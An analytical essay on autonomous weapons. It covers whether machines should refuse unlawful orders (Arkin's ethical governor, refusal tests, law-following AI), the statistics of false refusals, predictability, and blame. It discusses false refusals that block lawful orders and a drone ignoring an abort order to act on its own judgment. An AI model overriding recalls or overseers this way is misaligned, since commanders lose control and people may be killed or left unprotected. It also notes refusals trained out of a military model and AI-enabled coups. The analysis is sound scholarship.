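Every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that an ordinary person would recognise at once as criminal. This is a rule of customary international law, so it binds all states. A soldier who shoots prisoners on command cannot use the command as a defence. When an order is less obviously unlawful, many courts accept the defence if the soldier didn't know it was unlawful and could not reasonably have known, because soldiers can't be expected to know the law as well as lawyers do.

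Countries differ on which orders a soldier may refuse. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, call the American standard narrow because soldiers must refuse only orders that are clearly unlawful. They call the German standard wide because soldiers should also not carry out orders that violate human dignity, are of no use for service, or cannot reasonably be expected of them. The difference matters in court. An American lieutenant who refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war illegal failed to persuade a court, while a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on software that might support the same war.

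Programmers would have to choose a standard before the weapon received an order, and Grimal and Pollard expect each country to build in its own standard. They note that a machine has no career to lose and no comrades who might call it a coward, so some of the pressures that keep soldiers from refusing would disappear. But a machine also wouldn't have a conscience, and the German court had relied on the major's conscience.

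### Rules between the order and the trigger

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan asked whether a lethal machine should refuse an unethical order and answered with "an unequivocal yes". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had designed an "ethical governor" to refuse such orders. The governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, sits between the software that chooses an action and the hardware that fires.

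The governor first turns sensor readings into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The first of these counts as true only if the sensors' confidence exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor then checks two lists of rules. Prohibitions, F₁ to Fₘ, come mostly from the law of war, and obligations, O₁ to Oₙ, come from the orders for the particular mission. The weapon may fire only if

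¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

The governor evaluates an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one rule requires it. If both conditions hold, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It rejects the attack if even that combination would do too much collateral damage for a target of that importance.

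In the case of the buses, a prohibition on attacking civilians would apply, so the governor would block the attack and give the operator the reason. It can also make an attack less destructive, but it cannot start one.

People stay responsible throughout. Before a mission, the operator has to read and tick every rule that could require the weapon to kill. After a warning, a human may also override a prohibition by explicitly accepting responsibility for the result. Arkin and colleagues would reserve overrides for an "imminent catastrophe", a phrase they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. They also keep machine learning out of the ethical components, except for changes that people can inspect between missions, so that anyone can read and correct the rules.

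The weak point in Arkin's design is recognition. If the camera software labels a bus as an army truck, the rules will give the wrong answer even when the weapon applies them correctly. The design assumes that engineers will eventually solve this problem. It's also unclear whether anyone has used the design. When Hyman, a science writer, asked Arkin about the Pentagon's intentions, Arkin replied that "you never really know".

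Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked with small humanoid robots at Tufts University, put the check earlier, at the point where the robot accepts a command. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017), they list five tests:

1. Does the robot know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
3. Can it do it right now?
4. Does its relationship to the person giving the command oblige it to obey?
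5. Would the task break an ethical or other norm, for example by causing needless damage?

When a person told one of their robots to walk forward off the edge of a table, it refused because it detected no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. The robot could not check the promise, so someone could easily deceive such a machine. An officer who wanted the buses bombed could similarly tell a drone that the passengers had got off.

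In an earlier Scientific American article about this work, *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say “No”*, the robot's general rule is that it is "allowed to not perform" an action that could cause harm. This permits the robot to refuse, whereas a soldier has a duty to refuse an unlawful order. A weapon that was only permitted to refuse could still bomb the buses, so its designers would also have to specify when it must refuse.

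A more recent proposal does not rely on hand-written rules. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should obey the people they work for only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would do anything they were told. They point out that language models can already read statutes in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the law into code. They would also place legal duties directly on the agents.

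This approach could deal with orders that no programmer had foreseen, but nobody can read the rule inside a trained model, and a model that can state the law may still not follow it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check outside the agent. Each system would be registered to an identified person, and software would test each of the system's acts against machine-readable legal documents as it happens. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. An outside check would still depend on the weapon's own data about its target.

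### An order to launch

Grimal and Pollard's "robot rules of engagement" are the most detailed plan for testing orders as well as attacks. The machine first authenticates the order. It then checks that the target is military, the attack is proportionate, and the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. Next it compares the order with other treaties and national military manuals, and checks for signs of a bad motive such as revenge. If the order fails at any stage, the machine refuses in one of three ways. In a "passive" refusal, it reports the problem to the person who gave the order and lets them give a similar order again. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order at once but accepts similar ones later. In a "preventative" refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

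They test this idea on a hypothetical nuclear war. The president of one nuclear power authorises an attack on another. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. An AI system on the submarine has to assess the order.

The system checks the president's codes, which are valid. It would refuse if it found that the target was a city's population, but here the target is a military base. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the system might treat the strike as proportionate if strategic command had authorised the launch and all the expected civilian deaths. This seems a poor test, because the machine would rely on somebody senior's approval instead of assessing the order itself.

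Under the test of precautions, if the system calculates that conventional weapons would achieve a similar result, it should hold the launch at least until it has more information. A machine built to the narrow American standard would probably let the same order through, because it is not manifestly unlawful. Finally, the system looks for signs that someone has overwritten the order or given it maliciously.

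Despite the stakes, Grimal and Pollard choose a passive refusal at this point rather than a preventative one, because they want strategic decisions to stay with humans and think the machine should offer something like a "gut feeling". But with communications down, the system cannot warn the president, so its warning goes to the submarine commander, who can still launch. Grimal and Pollard would therefore prefer to run the check as early as possible, perhaps in the briefcase the president uses to authorise a strike. If the check runs only after the order has gone out to several sites, one may refuse while another fires.

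Their flow chart also contains a mistake. The proportionality step checks whether the target's value is excessive compared with the military advantage, and refuses the attack if it is not. Followed literally, the step would compare the wrong things and block proportionate attacks. A human lawyer would see what they meant, but a program might not correct the mistake.

### Who would fire on the crowd?

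A ruler who wants to massacre protesters needs soldiers willing to shoot, and soldiers have sometimes refused. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that robots could let dictators crush their own people without fear that the troops would turn on them. *Stopping killer robots and other future threats*, a 2015 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed the same danger among the weapons' main drawbacks.

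More recent writers have extended the argument to democracies. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize power, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people. In a related point, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that an army of drones might need so few operators that a handful of people could use it without anyone else's agreement.

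If this is right, a machine's unfailing obedience is itself a danger, and a built-in ability to refuse could restore some of the lost protection. But that protection would be cruder than the kind soldiers provide. If each of 200 soldiers had a 5 per cent chance of refusing to shoot, a few would almost certainly refuse, and others might follow them. Two hundred drones running the same refusal filter would probably all refuse or all fire.

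The ruler could also have the filter removed. Developers have already trained refusals out of a military language model, and Arkin's governor has an override by design. To guard against tampering, Arkin requires two people to authorise any change to the stored laws of war. That would not stop a determined dictator, but the protection would then come from engineers and officials instead of soldiers, because the dictator would need their cooperation to remove the filter and some of them might refuse or tell the press.

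A subtler ruler would change the rules rather than order the weapon to break them. Grimal and Pollard discuss the American government's attempt under George W. Bush to define torture so narrowly that harsh interrogations fell outside it. A weapon programmed to follow the latest military manual would have applied the new definition. Grimal and Pollard propose programming weapons to put treaties above manuals, but this helps only if the ruler doesn't control the programming.

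Soldiers also hold back when the law allows them to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against autonomous weapons on this restraint. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy who was running while holding up his trousers. A filter that blocks only unlawful attacks would have allowed that shot. Arkin's governor would also fire if the mission's rules required an attack on enemy soldiers in that area, because its lists contain no exception for a soldier in that state.

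Shany and Shereshevsky accept that much better protection of civilians could outweigh their argument. They also concede that engineers might build weapons that imitate human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. I find their point about lost mercy more persuasive than their claim that autonomous weapons make outcomes "predetermined", because a person still chooses whether to launch the weapons.

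### Nine right refusals out of 209

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it refuses an order, because unlawful orders are rare in a disciplined army. Suppose a force gives its weapons 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the lawful ones. It refuses 9 unlawful orders and about 200 lawful ones, so only about 4 per cent of its refusals are right.

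In general, if a share p of orders is unlawful, the filter catches a share s of those and wrongly refuses a share f of the rest, the chance that a refused order really is unlawful is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

For half of the refusals to be right, the filter could wrongly refuse only 9 of the 9,990 lawful orders, or about 0.09 per cent. Current language models are far less accurate than that on difficult military questions. But the share of refusals that are right depends heavily on who gives the orders. If half of the 10,000 orders were unlawful, the same filter would refuse 4,500 of them and only 100 lawful ones, so about 98 per cent of its refusals would be right. The filter's refusals are therefore most often right when its operators give many unlawful orders, but those operators also have the most reason to remove it.

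A wrong refusal can get people killed, for instance if a drone will not attack the vehicles surrounding a trapped patrol. Wrong refusals do much less harm if the weapon refers the order back to a human instead of blocking it outright. Suppose a second officer reviews each refused order, confirming 95 per cent of the lawful ones and withdrawing 80 per cent of the unlawful ones. Only 5 per cent of the wrongly refused orders would then stay blocked, though 20 per cent of the unlawful orders the weapon had refused would go ahead.

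| Out of 10,000 orders | No filter | Refusal is final | A second officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders carried out | 10 | 1 | about 3 |
| Lawful orders blocked | 0 | about 200 | about 10 |
| Lawful orders delayed, then carried out | 0 | 0 | about 190 |

With the review, the weapon carries out about 190 more lawful orders and about two more unlawful ones. Whether that is better overall depends on what the orders are, since one of the unlawful ones might be the order to bomb the buses.

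The choice of reviewer matters more than it appears from the arithmetic. Sending the question back to the commander who gave the order can correct a mistake, but a commander who meant to give an unlawful order will confirm it. Only a different person with the authority to refuse is likely to stop a deliberately unlawful order. Any reviewer who sees about 22 false alarms for each real one may also start confirming everything.

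People can also defer to a robot too easily. In another of Briggs and Scheutz's experiments, a robot built a tower of cans and then protested when people told it to knock the tower down. The robot had no good reason to object, yet 12 of the 23 people who heard its protests left the tower standing. In a group whose robot obeyed without protest, everyone had the tower knocked down. If officers deferred to a weapon's refusals at the same rate, they would drop about half of the lawful orders it objected to.

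Asking also takes time and a working link, which a ship's gun under missile attack or a jammed drone may not have.

### Enemies, makers and the value of a life

An enemy who knows a weapon's rules can exploit them. One example rule in Arkin's design forbids attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark, so an enemy could park its missile launchers beside a museum. Human soldiers face the same trick, and using civilians or protected buildings as shields is itself unlawful. But a person can recognise the abuse and reconsider, whereas a simple distance rule would forbid the attack every time. The law is also less rigid, because a protected building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. A designer could add this exception, but an enemy could then try to make a real museum look like a military post.

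Commanders also worry that a supplier's values could override a lawful order, an objection the Pentagon raised against Anthropic. Readable rules address this worry fairly well. With a governor like Arkin's, the military can write the list of prohibitions itself and test each one. A refusal that the command had approved would be compatible with the White House's demand for systems that "respect the chain of command". A trained model offers less assurance. O'Keefe and colleagues would have it follow public law instead of a company's opinions, but the company would still choose the examples from which the model learned what the law means.

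Proportionality is the hardest part of the law to automate, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a programmer scores the advantage of destroying a bridge at 8 and expects 3 civilian deaths. The weapon attacks if each death counts as 2, for a total harm of 6, but refuses if each counts as 3, for a total of 9. Grimal and Pollard think programmers can, and would have to, assign values to people and objects. But the law does not specify these values, and reasonable commanders would disagree about them.

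This is a good argument for giving the machine a narrow veto. Soldiers do not have to refuse every order that a court might later find disproportionate. A weapon could similarly refuse only in clear cases, such as an attack on a marked hospital or on people who have surrendered, and refer doubtful cases like the bridge to a human. That would reduce false refusals, though the software would still have to detect the hospital.

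Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about military technology, wrote in a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, that armed forces must either show that they can build ethical weapons that never refuse orders or find a safe way to let weapons refuse while keeping humans in the loop.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel later argued that when a weapon stops a commander from breaking the law, the commander has not chosen to follow it. The commander's conduct is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing", and this weakens the human agency that lawful use is supposed to require. Amnesty International, by contrast, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon able to refuse would be better.

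Commanders who rely on the filter may stop checking for themselves and will then miss whatever it misses. This is a real risk, but the argument is weaker as an objection to refusal in general. The commander who ordered an attack on the buses has already made a choice, and investigators can hold that commander responsible for the attempt. The refusal also prevented the attack, which matters much more to the passengers.

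### A veto and a power to act

People who want weapons to refuse orders and people who fear disobedient weapons are often talking about different powers. A weapon with a veto fires only if its operator orders it and the rules permit it, so it can block an attack but can't start one alone. A weapon with the power to act against orders could fire, move or restrain someone if its own assessment was that the law required it, whatever its operator wanted.

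A weapon that wrongly vetoes a lawful order stays idle. That can be deadly when the weapon is protecting someone, but the commander may be able to send another weapon or a crewed aircraft. If a weapon that can act on its own judgment makes the same error about the law, it may attack people nobody ordered it to attack. The drone that ignored an abort order because it was protecting a trapped patrol was using this power.

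A preventative refusal applies to orders that nobody has given yet, so a mistake could disable a weapon for the rest of a battle. In a footnote, Grimal and Pollard also imagine an AI system serving as a kind of military police officer, which would need rules on using force to arrest soldiers on its own side. Such a machine could stop human soldiers from carrying out a massacre, whereas a weapon that can only refuse orders could not. It could also arrest the wrong soldiers, and its makers would have to decide in advance whose orders counted as lawful in a disputed election or a coup.

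Designers who want the weapon to have only a veto would have to let it refuse orders to attack but not orders to stop. They would have to exempt a recall even though it may be a mistake, or even unlawful if it abandons people the force had a duty to protect, because a weapon that can reject a recall on legal grounds can keep fighting if it applies the law wrongly.

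## What does it mean for a machine that decides to be predictable?

Whether or not a weapon can refuse orders, the commander who launches it wants to know beforehand what it will do. The commander of the drone over the road may be sure it will attack vehicles and fairly sure it will hit most of the ones it aims at, but have no idea which one it will attack first. Some writers would call that drone predictable and others would not, because they disagree about what someone has to foresee.

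### Behaviour, effects or success

Wallach (2016), an ethicist, defined predictability in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva. He considered a weapon predictable if, within the task limits its designers had in mind, "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result". He added that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, so predictability comes in degrees, which can in theory be expressed as probabilities. He thought the talks needed a definition only because reliability, the older engineering standard, was no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines.

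Wallach's definition ties predictability to success. Suppose a missile misses whenever it rains, and everyone in the regiment knows this. They can foresee each miss, but the missile doesn't count as predictable under his definition because a miss is not the intended result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in given circumstances, including its effects, and reliability as how consistently the weapon works as intended. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing the process, for instance that a landmine explodes when enough weight presses on it. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome, and nobody who lays a mine knows who will step on it or when. Munitions that search for radars, like the Harpy, are also unpredictable in the broad sense,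 and their users may not know whether civilians will be near the target.

Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, as the ICRC accepts, because something in its surroundings triggers the attack at a time and place its user doesn't know. The useful comparison is therefore how unpredictable each weapon is. A mine can stay active for years, whereas the Harpy can circle for only two and a half hours.

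*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws a related distinction using the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may perform as well as it did in testing, which Holland Michel calls technical predictability. But the people who send it in don't know what the tunnels contain, so they can't anticipate its exact actions. He calls this operational unpredictability.

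*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the founding paper of a research programme by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others, is mostly about predicting results, such as success or safety, rather than exact actions. Passengers in a self-driving car on a mountain road want to know whether they will arrive safely, not how the car will take each bend. The predicted result can also be a total. An army that laid 10,000 mines might forecast fairly well how many people they would injure in a year without being able to predict who those people would be.

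### Two weapons and the weather

One machine can be much easier to rely on than another with the same success rate. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average. One mostly fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who checks the map or the weather can tell whether to get in. Two of the others fail with no obvious pattern.

The same contrast matters for weapons. Suppose weapon A succeeds on 90 per cent of its missions, and nobody can find a pattern in its failures. Weapon B succeeds 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 4 per cent of the time in fog. If 80 per cent of B's missions take place in clear weather and the rest in fog, it succeeds on 80 per cent of all its missions (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 4).

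We can measure how predictable each weapon is by having an observer state a probability of success, f, before every mission. The result, V, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the observer's error is (f − V)². The average error over many missions is called the Brier score, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

For weapon A, the best forecast is 0.9 for every mission. It is off by 0.1 on nine missions out of ten and by 0.9 on the tenth, so the score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For weapon B, the observer forecasts 0.99 in clear weather and 0.04 in fog. The average squared error is 0.0099 in clear weather and 0.0384 in fog, so the score is 0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 0.0384, or about 0.016.

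B is less reliable than A but much more predictable, and a commander can use that predictability to reduce failures. In 1,000 missions, A would fail about 100 times. If the commander used B only on the 800 clear missions, it would fail about 8 times, but the 200 foggy missions would be left undone, which wouldn't help troops trapped in the fog. Sending A on those 200 would add about 20 failures, for a total of about 28.

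But B is predictable only to someone who knows the weather. An observer who knows only B's overall success rate would have to forecast 0.8 every time and would score 0.16, which is worse than the score for A. With a weather report that is right 90 per cent of the time in both fog and clear weather, B would be only slightly more predictable than A.

| What the observer knows | Score for weapon A | Score for weapon B |
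|---|---|---|
| Only the overall success rate | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| A weather report that is right 90 per cent of the time | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| The actual weather | 0.09 | 0.016 |

Predictability therefore belongs to a system, an observer and a body of information together. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition of unpredictability, which in simplified form is

Q = min E[(f(I) − V)²]

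Here I is the observer's information, E is the average over missions, and the minimum is over every forecasting method the observer has the data, time and computing power to use. *PredictaBoard* (2025) adapts the idea into a benchmark for language models.

The paper reports a real test in which more information had this effect. Researchers forecast whether AI agents would complete navigation tasks in a virtual world. Forecasts based on the overall success rate scored 0.248. Forecasts for the same agents scored 0.154 when they took account of which agent it was and the reward's size, distance and position. Weapon A might become predictable in this way too. If an engineer discovered that it failed exactly when the target's engine was cold, its score would fall to zero for anyone who could check the engine.

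The score doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. If B's bombs land in empty fields when it fails and A's land on ambulances, the case for B is much stronger. If the reverse is true, B's advantage may disappear.

The observer predicting the machine's behaviour can also be the machine itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as an AI agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and treats it as one part of reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows this usage, which differs from the ICRC's.

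Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings were noticeably better calibrated, so tasks rated at 80 per cent succeeded closer to 80 per cent of the time. But on one of the two benchmarks, the ratings had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. Similarly, an observer who forecasts 0.9 before each of weapon A's missions is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which mission will fail.

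They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those now on sale, so current agents may judge themselves more accurately. A weapon would also have to make its estimate before the strike, when it would have less information.

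### Determinism, reliability and understanding

A machine is deterministic if the same history h always leads to the same action, but a deterministic machine can still be unpredictable. A camera drone's recognition network may give the same picture the same score every time, but nobody can foresee the exact picture its camera will take of a muddy lorry at dusk. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes this point about computer systems in general. Even an observer who has the picture may have no quicker way to find the score than to run the network.

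Randomness does not rule out prediction either. A drone could choose at random among ten safe routes home to avoid an ambush, and its crew could count on its return without knowing the route. Systems can also be less deterministic than engineers might expect. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the settings allowed it, and the same model often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Tiny rounding differences and server load can change a result.

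A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. A landmine may explode every time someone steps on it, but no one knows who that will be. A rifle with no firing pin is predictable but unreliable, since it never fires. Predictability is therefore worth having only together with a reasonable chance of success.

Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system did what it did. Anyone could understand a recognition program that labels everything "tank" and predict its next label. But to predict when that label will be wrong, an observer has to know which objects are not tanks, which is what the program was supposed to determine.

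Wood uses a combat assault dog to show that something can be predictable without being well understood. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but its handler can usually tell what it is about to do. An animal psychologist may understand much better what drives dogs but be worse at predicting what this one will do.

### Who benefits from explanations?

Wood uses the dog to argue against relying too heavily on "explainable AI", meaning systems that give people reasons for their outputs. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC treat explainability as relevant to military AI. Wood thinks it mainly helps designers, who can use the reasons to find and fix faults.

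Wood argues that explanations help much less once the weapon is in use. If the weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. A supervisor with a few seconds to act cannot read a long explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters. Explanations can also mislead. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image program had to highlight the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky" and the parts that supported "transverse flute". It highlighted nearly the same parts for both.

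Some evidence, however, suggests that a language model's explanations can help predict its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to guess the model's answer to an altered question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. People guessed more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations also helped other AI models make such predictions, and in the best cases corrected about a third of the wrong ones.

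These results count against the general claim that explanations don't help users predict a system. But they come from written questions, not from people supervising a weapon under fire. They suggest that explanations would be most useful in training, where an operator could study a drone's explanations for weeks and learn when it tends to go wrong. Wood himself concedes that knowing why a weapon picks its targets might help soldiers learn more quickly when not to use it.

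His alternative is to pair each system with a handler who knows it well. A handler might work with the same dog for years, but an update could replace a drone's recognition network overnight, so the handler may no longer know the system well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version.

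### Delegating what nobody can foresee

Commanders delegate decisions partly because they cannot foresee every situation. If the drone's commander knew before launch which vehicles would come down the road and when, a list of timed strikes would be enough, and the weapon would not need to select targets. The weapon is useful because its actions, given by the policy π(a | h), depend on parts of the history h that nobody knows at launch. A commander who insisted on predicting each act exactly would lose this benefit.

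This is the main reason to send out a weapon that searches for targets, but it isn't the only reason to delegate. A ship's crew may know exactly what the Phalanx should do about each missile and use its automatic mode only because it is faster.

In response to the tunnel drone example, Wood argues that nobody can say exactly what soldiers sent into the tunnels will do either. He thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the drone will do given various inputs. This works well for the Phalanx, because anyone who has its criteria can work out whether it would fire at an object with a certain speed and course, without knowing whether such an object will appear.

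A commander can list the situations a drone might meet, but this works less well when the drone uses a trained network to recognize objects, because the list will not be detailed enough to determine what the network does in each situation. "A tractor in a muddy field", for example, describes countless different pictures, and the network may label some of them "tank".

### Predicting limits instead of acts

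A commander can also predict that a weapon's every act will fall within certain limits, without predicting which act it will be. If L is the set of acts the commander would accept, the commander predicts that the weapon will choose an act in L whatever history it meets. Similarly, a chess player who cannot guess a strong program's next move still knows that the move will be legal. This kind of predictability allows delegation, because the weapon can respond to whatever it finds as long as it stays inside L.

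Limiting the conditions of use can help in a similar way. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which an observer can forecast that a system will work, such as clear weather for weapon B. The ICRC thinks that restricting a weapon's task, surroundings, time and area makes the consequences of using it more predictable.

How far a commander can trust such a prediction depends partly on what the weapon has to measure. The weapon needs only a working clock to stop after forty minutes. It needs to know its position to stay over two kilometres of road, and an enemy can fake satellite signals. It has to recognise military vehicles to attack only them, so the prediction, like the rules in Arkin's governor, is only as reliable as the camera software's labels.

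An attack can also stay within the limits and still be wrong. Suppose 50 vehicles will use the road during those forty minutes, and 10 of them are civilian. If time and place are the only limits, the drone could hit all 10 civilian vehicles without breaking either. The commander could shrink L until it contained no unacceptable act, but on this road that might mean listing the permitted vehicles one by one, which leaves very little to delegate. On open sea with no civilian ships or aircraft nearby, the commander could leave L fairly wide. The answer therefore works best where almost anything the weapon might hit is a lawful target.

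A prediction that every act will stay within the limits is also much stronger than a prediction that one act will. If each act has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying within them, independently of the others, the chance that all do is about 90 per cent for 100 acts and about 37 per cent for 1,000. Acts that are acceptable individually can also have an unacceptable combined effect. For example, if each of five drones is allowed to destroy one bridge, together they could leave a town with no way out.

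The hardest limits to set are those against mistakes nobody has thought of. Wood and Rebera warn that users of an opaque weapon may not know what errors it could make, and so may be unable to restrict its use to prevent them. In a later UNIDIR report, Holland Michel called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That seems too strong for a gun that follows a few fixed rules, but it is a reasonable worry about a weapon that uses machine learning to recognize targets.

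Weapon B's commander might follow the clear-weather rule exactly and still be surprised by what the weapon does. If the first strike set a lorry on fire and smoke drifted across the road, the smoke might obscure the camera's view almost as much as fog does. The 99 per cent success rate would be a poor guide to the second strike if it came from missions on which nothing was burning.

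## Why does predictability matter when the decision is lethal?

Whether the commander surprised by the smoke did anything wrong depends largely on what a careful person would have expected before launch. The law of war judges attackers by their reasonable expectations as well as by results, so someone who cannot roughly foresee what a weapon will do has trouble obeying the law. Foresight also affects who can fairly be blamed afterwards and how much damage a mistake does before anyone stops it.

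### Expected harm and anticipated advantage

Under the rule of proportionality, a commander must compare two forecasts, the civilian harm that "may be expected" from an attack and the military advantage "anticipated". The wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined but the US has not. A commander who had good reason to expect an empty road has not broken the rule if a bus comes round the bend. But a commander who has no basis for predicting an attack's effects cannot make the comparison.

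Suppose ten civilian vehicles with two people in each will use the road during the drone's flight. For each vehicle, there is a probability q that the drone mistakes it for a military vehicle and kills both people inside. The expected number of civilian deaths is therefore 20q. If trials on similar roads give an estimate of 1 per cent for q, the expected number is 0.2, which the commander can weigh against the value of stopping the column.

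Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that something about this road raises q to 50 per cent, perhaps the mattresses and water tanks that refugees tie to their roofs. The expected number of deaths becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18, and most of that comes from the unlikely case. A commander who hadn't considered that case would underestimate the expected deaths by a factor of about six.

A commander can always assign a probability to the unknown and complete the calculation, but with a poorly understood weapon, the one-in-ten figure would be a guess. A guess of one in two would make the expected number 5.1, and the attack might be disproportionate.

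The duty of distinction also requires foresight. Under the protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, and banning those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, would put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

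Precaution requires attackers to choose the weapon and tactics that will spare civilians as far as feasible, so they must compare the harm they expect from the drone with what they expect from alternatives such as a guided missile. They must also verify the target. Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law and singling out the particular target, and argues that the duty attaches to the specific person or object selected. If that is right, a commander who approves "military vehicles on this road" has not finished verifying. Someone must either check each vehicle later or have good grounds, before launch, to expect the drone's own checks to be adequate.

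Even a correct check can go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow and then return to its passengers before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to describe what the weapon does when soldiers use it as intended, and they can't do that if they can't predict its effects. States outside the treaty, including the US, also review weapons. A Ukrainian delegate to the UN talks pointed out that some of these states review weapons effectively, while some parties to the treaty have no review procedure.

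### Right answers for unknown reasons

Commanders rely on these reviews. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons they receive are lawful, within any limits the review sets. He then asks ten questions about AI whose outputs nobody can explain, and several of them cast doubt on that assumption.

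One question is whether good test results are enough. A system might reach the right answers for the wrong reasons in every test, then apply the same reasoning in combat with disastrous results. Another is whether several linked AI systems could be impossible to explain as a whole even if each one can be explained. He also asks whether such a system can count as discriminating at all.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds by policy, based on what the system is for and what would happen if it went wrong. On a scale of zero to ten, he thinks a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and most uses of force a high score. He does not say how to measure trustworthiness. Testers would also have to reproduce the data and tasks the system will meet, list everything that could make it go wrong, and find out whether it reliably warns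 its operator when it isn't working as designed.

The duties concern effects, so a lack of explanation probably wouldn't make a weapon unlawful by itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. But next year's patients will mostly resemble this year's, whereas an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers never saw. An explanation is useful as evidence of how the weapon would behave in those conditions. If engineers discovered that a network recognised tanks by the mud around them, a reviewer could restrict its use before it mistook a tractor in a wet field for a tank.

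Some lawyers might conclude that autonomy is unlawful wherever nobody can explain the process. Boothby doubts that a country fighting for survival would give up a large advantage for that reason. This prediction is probably correct, but it isn't a legal argument.

### Who takes the blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He then imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asks who could be held responsible.

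Sparrow argues that the programmers may not be responsible if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. More fundamentally, an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the aircraft into battle, but the more autonomous it is, the less those orders determine what it attacks. The machine chose what to attack, but nobody can punish it because it cannot suffer. Since none of them can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

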